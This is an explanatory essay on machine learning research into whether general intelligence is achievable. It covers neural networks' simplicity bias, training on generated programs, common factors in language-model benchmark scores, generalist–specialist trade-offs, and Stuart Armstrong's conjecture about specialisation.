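In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of this preference to see how much it matters. They used rules that give a yes-or-no verdict on each of the 128 possible sets of answers to seven yes-or-no questions. A network learned the correct verdicts for 64 sets and had to predict the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ rules fit any 64 verdicts, and a learner that picks one of these rules at random does no better than chance on the other 64.

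Before training, a network's parameters are random numbers. In the type of network tested, a narrow spread of these numbers makes simple rules likely, and a wide spread makes complex ones more likely. A network with a narrow spread and one with a wide spread both learned to fit all 64 training examples. When the true rule was simple, the network with the narrow spread made far fewer mistakes on the other 64 examples. When the rule was very complex, both did badly.

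Even the version with the wide spread strongly favoured simple rules. Before training, it was about 10²⁵ times as likely to compute one of the simplest rules as an average one. This wasn't enough, because the number of rules roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. There are about a trillion times as many 60-bit rules as 20-bit rules, so a learner will usually choose a complex rule unless each 60-bit rule is about a trillion times less likely than each 20-bit one. In the version with the narrow spread, a rule's probability roughly halved with each extra bit, which cancelled the growth in the number of rules. This is close to the weighting in Solomonoff induction, though nobody designed the network to have it.

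Mingard and colleagues also found that a wider spread led to more mistakes on handwritten digits and small photographs. They could weaken the networks' preference for simplicity but not make it much stronger, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the usual strength is best.

The preference could come from a network's structure or from the training method, usually gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. If the structure is responsible, randomly chosen parameters that fit the training examples should also generalise well. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) points out that the experiment in which random parameters did badly used at most 32 training examples, while the one in which they did well used many more.

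They tested networks of intermediate size, with about 76,000 to 152,000 parameters that could each take only two values, on images of digits and clothing. No computer could check all 2⁷⁶⁰⁰⁰ settings, so they used a sampling method from physics to estimate how many of the settings that fit the training images reach each level of accuracy on new ones. They did this with 30, 300 and 600 training images, and the advantage of gradient descent over a random pick from the settings that fit generally shrank as the number of images grew. At least in small networks like these, much of the preference therefore seems to be built into the network's structure, which is the same whatever task the network is learning.

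### Learning from programs alone

If many kinds of real data share patterns, a network might learn some of them without seeing any real data. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of networks from scratch. One network writes programs in a language much like BF, the reference machine in Legg and Veness's test, and the other learns to predict the programs' output. The first network gets a reward when its programs teach the second something that builds on what the second has already learned. The researchers used scores on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, but neither network trained on real data.

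The second network's predictions on text, images, speech and melodies improved smoothly as computation grew. It could also learn new tasks from a few examples without changing its parameters. For instance, it reversed strings of symbols almost perfectly. When adding numbers, it started to get the lower half of the binary digits right after about four examples and the upper half after about eight.

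Programs drawn at random, with shorter ones more likely, were much less useful for training. In 164 million of them, the researchers found sequences with a constant step, such as 1, 3, 5, 7, but no Fibonacci numbers or powers of 3, both of which the program-writing network produced early on. In practice, then, a learner with limited computing power needs a way to find useful programs as well as a preference for short ones.

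This is the most direct evidence here that very different kinds of data share patterns, because the network could not otherwise have improved at predicting both speech and text. But better prediction is still far from excellence. The networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and training on programs could not teach them facts such as the capital of Peru. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish such "contingent information" from universal structure, and accept that a system can learn these facts only by interacting with the world.

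Ebtekar and colleagues add that training on programs can't fully explain the success, because a network could fit the programs' outputs perfectly and still behave in any way on new data. Part of the success, they argue, must come from the network's inductive bias. They also ask of Goldblum's argument, "low complexity relative to what, and why?" Their answer is the information vantage point.

### A common factor in test scores

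Another way to look for what tasks have in common is to compare many AI systems on many tests. If models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at law and programming, a single number for each model will predict much of its performance on all three. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence, measures how far this is true. As *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, it separates the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each.

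A test's loading is its correlation with the shared factor, and the square of the loading is the proportion of the test's variation that the factor accounts for. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which the average loading was 0.81 and the factor accounted for 65.6% of all the variation in scores.

Recent analyses give similar or higher figures. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explains 75% of the variation in 156 language models' scores on ten tests. Every test had a loading above 0.76, so the factor accounts for more than half the variation on each. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70%, and two weaker ones are also detectable. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives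 90%, compared with the 40–60% usually found in people, but it covers only 19 models and five tests.

The same study found almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge. Some pairs of tests had scores from as few as five models, so neither the 90% nor the 0.04 is very reliable. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found that a general ability explained nearly all the differences between models on two broad tests, but much less on tests of mathematics, multi-step reasoning and following instructions.

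A common factor can reflect differences in size rather than a common skill. Large libraries have more books than small ones on both botany and law, so a factor analysis of libraries would find a strong general factor, even though a botany book doesn't help with a legal question. Similarly, language models with more parameters have usually been trained on more data about every subject. In an early study of 29 models, the main factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, so differences in size could account for about half of the variation in that factor.

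This is a serious objection to reading the factor as evidence of one underlying ability. It matters less for whether one system can excel at many tasks, since a large library is good for both botany and law. It matters more for new tasks, because a system with a single broad skill might handle a job nobody trained it for, whereas a large library with no books on beekeeping can't help a beekeeper.

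The choice of tests limits the evidence too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* suggests that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing, which would inflate the common factor. Factor analysis also explains only differences between models. If every model scored zero at plumbing, plumbing would contribute nothing to the analysis, and the common factor could still be just as strong.

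### Generalists against specialists

Positive correlations also don't show that a system can cover many tasks without doing worse at each one, because the models differ in size. A large model can beat a small one at every task and still be worse at each than a specialist of its own size. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that, with limited resources, a system that concentrates on one task should do better at it than a system that also has to cover unrelated ones.

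Almost by definition, the best possible specialist is never worse than a generalist, because someone building a specialist can always copy the generalist if nothing better is available. But this doesn't show how much better the specialist is, and a superintelligence only has to beat humans. Suppose that the error on a task halves whenever a system devotes ten times as much capacity to it. If a specialist that devotes 1,000 units to one task has an error of 2%, a generalist that divides 1,000 units equally among ten tasks has an error of 4% on each. If humans have an error of 10%, the generalist beats them at all ten tasks, even though a specialist beats it at each one.

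The division into equal shares is the worst case for the generalist, because it assumes that nothing learned on one task helps with another. In practice, learning several tasks together can help or hurt performance. Goldfeder and colleagues stress the harmful case, called negative transfer. It can arise when tasks compete for the same parameters, or when a parameter must be raised to reduce the error on one task but lowered to reduce the error on another.

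Sharing data between tasks helps most when data are scarce and the tasks are alike. For example, a courier firm wants to estimate the average delay in each of two towns, where individual delays typically vary by 10 minutes around the average. It can make a separate estimate for each town or use one pooled average for both. The pooled average draws on twice as much data but ignores any difference between the towns. With records of ten deliveries in each town, the pooled average has the smaller expected squared error if the true averages differ by less than about 4.5 minutes. With 1,000 deliveries in each town, it does so only if they differ by less than about 27 seconds.

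The firm can combine the two by keeping a shared average and adding a correction for each town, which starts near zero and grows only as evidence for it accumulates. Goldblum and colleagues recommend the same principle for neural networks. They combined a small image network, which does well on small collections of photographs, with a large one that does well on big collections, and set the combination to favor the small one. The combination did well on both small and big collections. The extra flexibility takes some capacity, but much less than learning everything twice if the tasks have a lot in common.

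In their experiment with computer-written programs, Cowsik and colleagues also trained specialist networks on strings from artificial grammars, whose nested phrases resemble those of human language. These networks predicted text and computer code better than the more general networks trained on programs, as Goldfeder and colleagues would expect, but did much worse on images, music and speech. However, the two kinds of network differed in their training data, not in how many tasks had to share their parameters, so the comparison doesn't measure how much performance is lost by dividing a fixed capacity among tasks.

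### Does a system of specialists count as one system?

Some large models reduce the conflict between tasks by sending different inputs through different parts of the network. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each piece of input to one or a few of many sub-networks, called "experts". If the router picks two of 64 experts, only those two run at that step, although the computer still has to store all 64. Training one expert leaves the others unchanged, so tasks that use different experts interfere with each other less.

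Goldfeder and colleagues call this "a technological acknowledgment" of the limits of generality, because such models do best through internal specialisation. That may accurately describe how the models work, but it isn't a reason to deny that the whole is one system. By that standard a person wouldn't be one system either, since they also describe the brain as "a system of systems". The relevant test is whether the whole can take on a task and do it well, however it works inside.

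A collection of specialist programs would fail that test if a person had to choose the right one every time. Automating the choice is fairly easy when there are examples with known answers. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if 100 million models were all tested on 20,000 examples, the best model's error on new cases would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples.

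Combining specialists on a single job is harder. A participant in a 2014 online discussion gave the example of planning an expedition like Columbus's. The planner has to decide how much time to spend charming royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew, and each decision affects the others. Three programs that each excelled at one of these tasks would still need something to weigh their advice.

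### Armstrong's conjecture

That discussion followed *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong sets the no-free-lunch theorems aside as uninteresting, but asks whether a more damaging theorem might be true. Generalising might be so hard that any system covering many domains would be pitifully weak compared with specialists.

He illustrates this with social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored from 0 to 100. A system's power is the product of the three scores, so a serious weakness in any one greatly reduces it. He then supposes that three designs take equal effort to build.

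| Design | Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Partly specialised | 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Highly specialised | 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The highly specialised design wins, even though the formula penalises weaknesses. Combining a social specialist with a spatial one would give scores of 100, 100 and 5, for a power of 50,000, if each kept its full ability. But Armstrong supposes that they interfere with each other and score only 21, 21 and 5, for a power of 2,205, which is less than the social specialist has alone. The result depends almost entirely on how well different abilities combine, and he made up the numbers to show what a world without general intelligence could look like.

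Armstrong remained convinced that general intelligence is possible, and gave several reasons to doubt the conjecture. Engineers might successfully network specialists together, or build a system good at writing specialised programs for itself. One reader objected that humans can specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, before evolution has produced a dedicated species for any of them. Armstrong replied that a minimum of understanding and planning may go a long way, and that humans took a long time to reach their present power. If so, further gains in generality may not be equally valuable.

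His main evidence was that researchers had hoped for general intelligence since the 1950s, but by 2014 had made great progress in narrow areas and very little towards generality. He argued that this should lower our estimate of how feasible general intelligence is. By the same reasoning, the success of general models since then should raise it.

### From specialised designs to a shared one

Engineers already use less specialised designs than they once did. Goldblum and colleagues describe how early systems relied on methods made for one field, such as hand-crafted features for recognising images. Neural networks replaced these methods, at first with a separate design for each kind of data, such as convolutional networks for images. A single design, the transformer, can now do the same range of tasks.

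Two systems with the same design can still be specialists, such as a transformer trained only on photographs and another trained only on text. The language models in the factor analyses are better evidence, since each is a single system tested in several fields. But their scores can be correlated without being high.

The transformer is also limited because it does a bounded amount of computation for each input, which keeps it from carrying out many simple procedures that would generalise well. Goldblum and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers failed at simple recursive problems, which are solved by first solving smaller versions of the same problem. A model can compute more by writing out intermediate steps, and Ebtekar and colleagues see this as a move towards general-purpose computation, although the model can still work with only a finite length of text.

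Weak spots like these don't by themselves show the trade-off in Armstrong's example, since a system can also be bad at a task because its design doesn't suit the task or because it has had little practice. To find out whether improving one ability weakens others, one would have to compare successive models on the same tasks and check whether scores fall on some as they rise on others.
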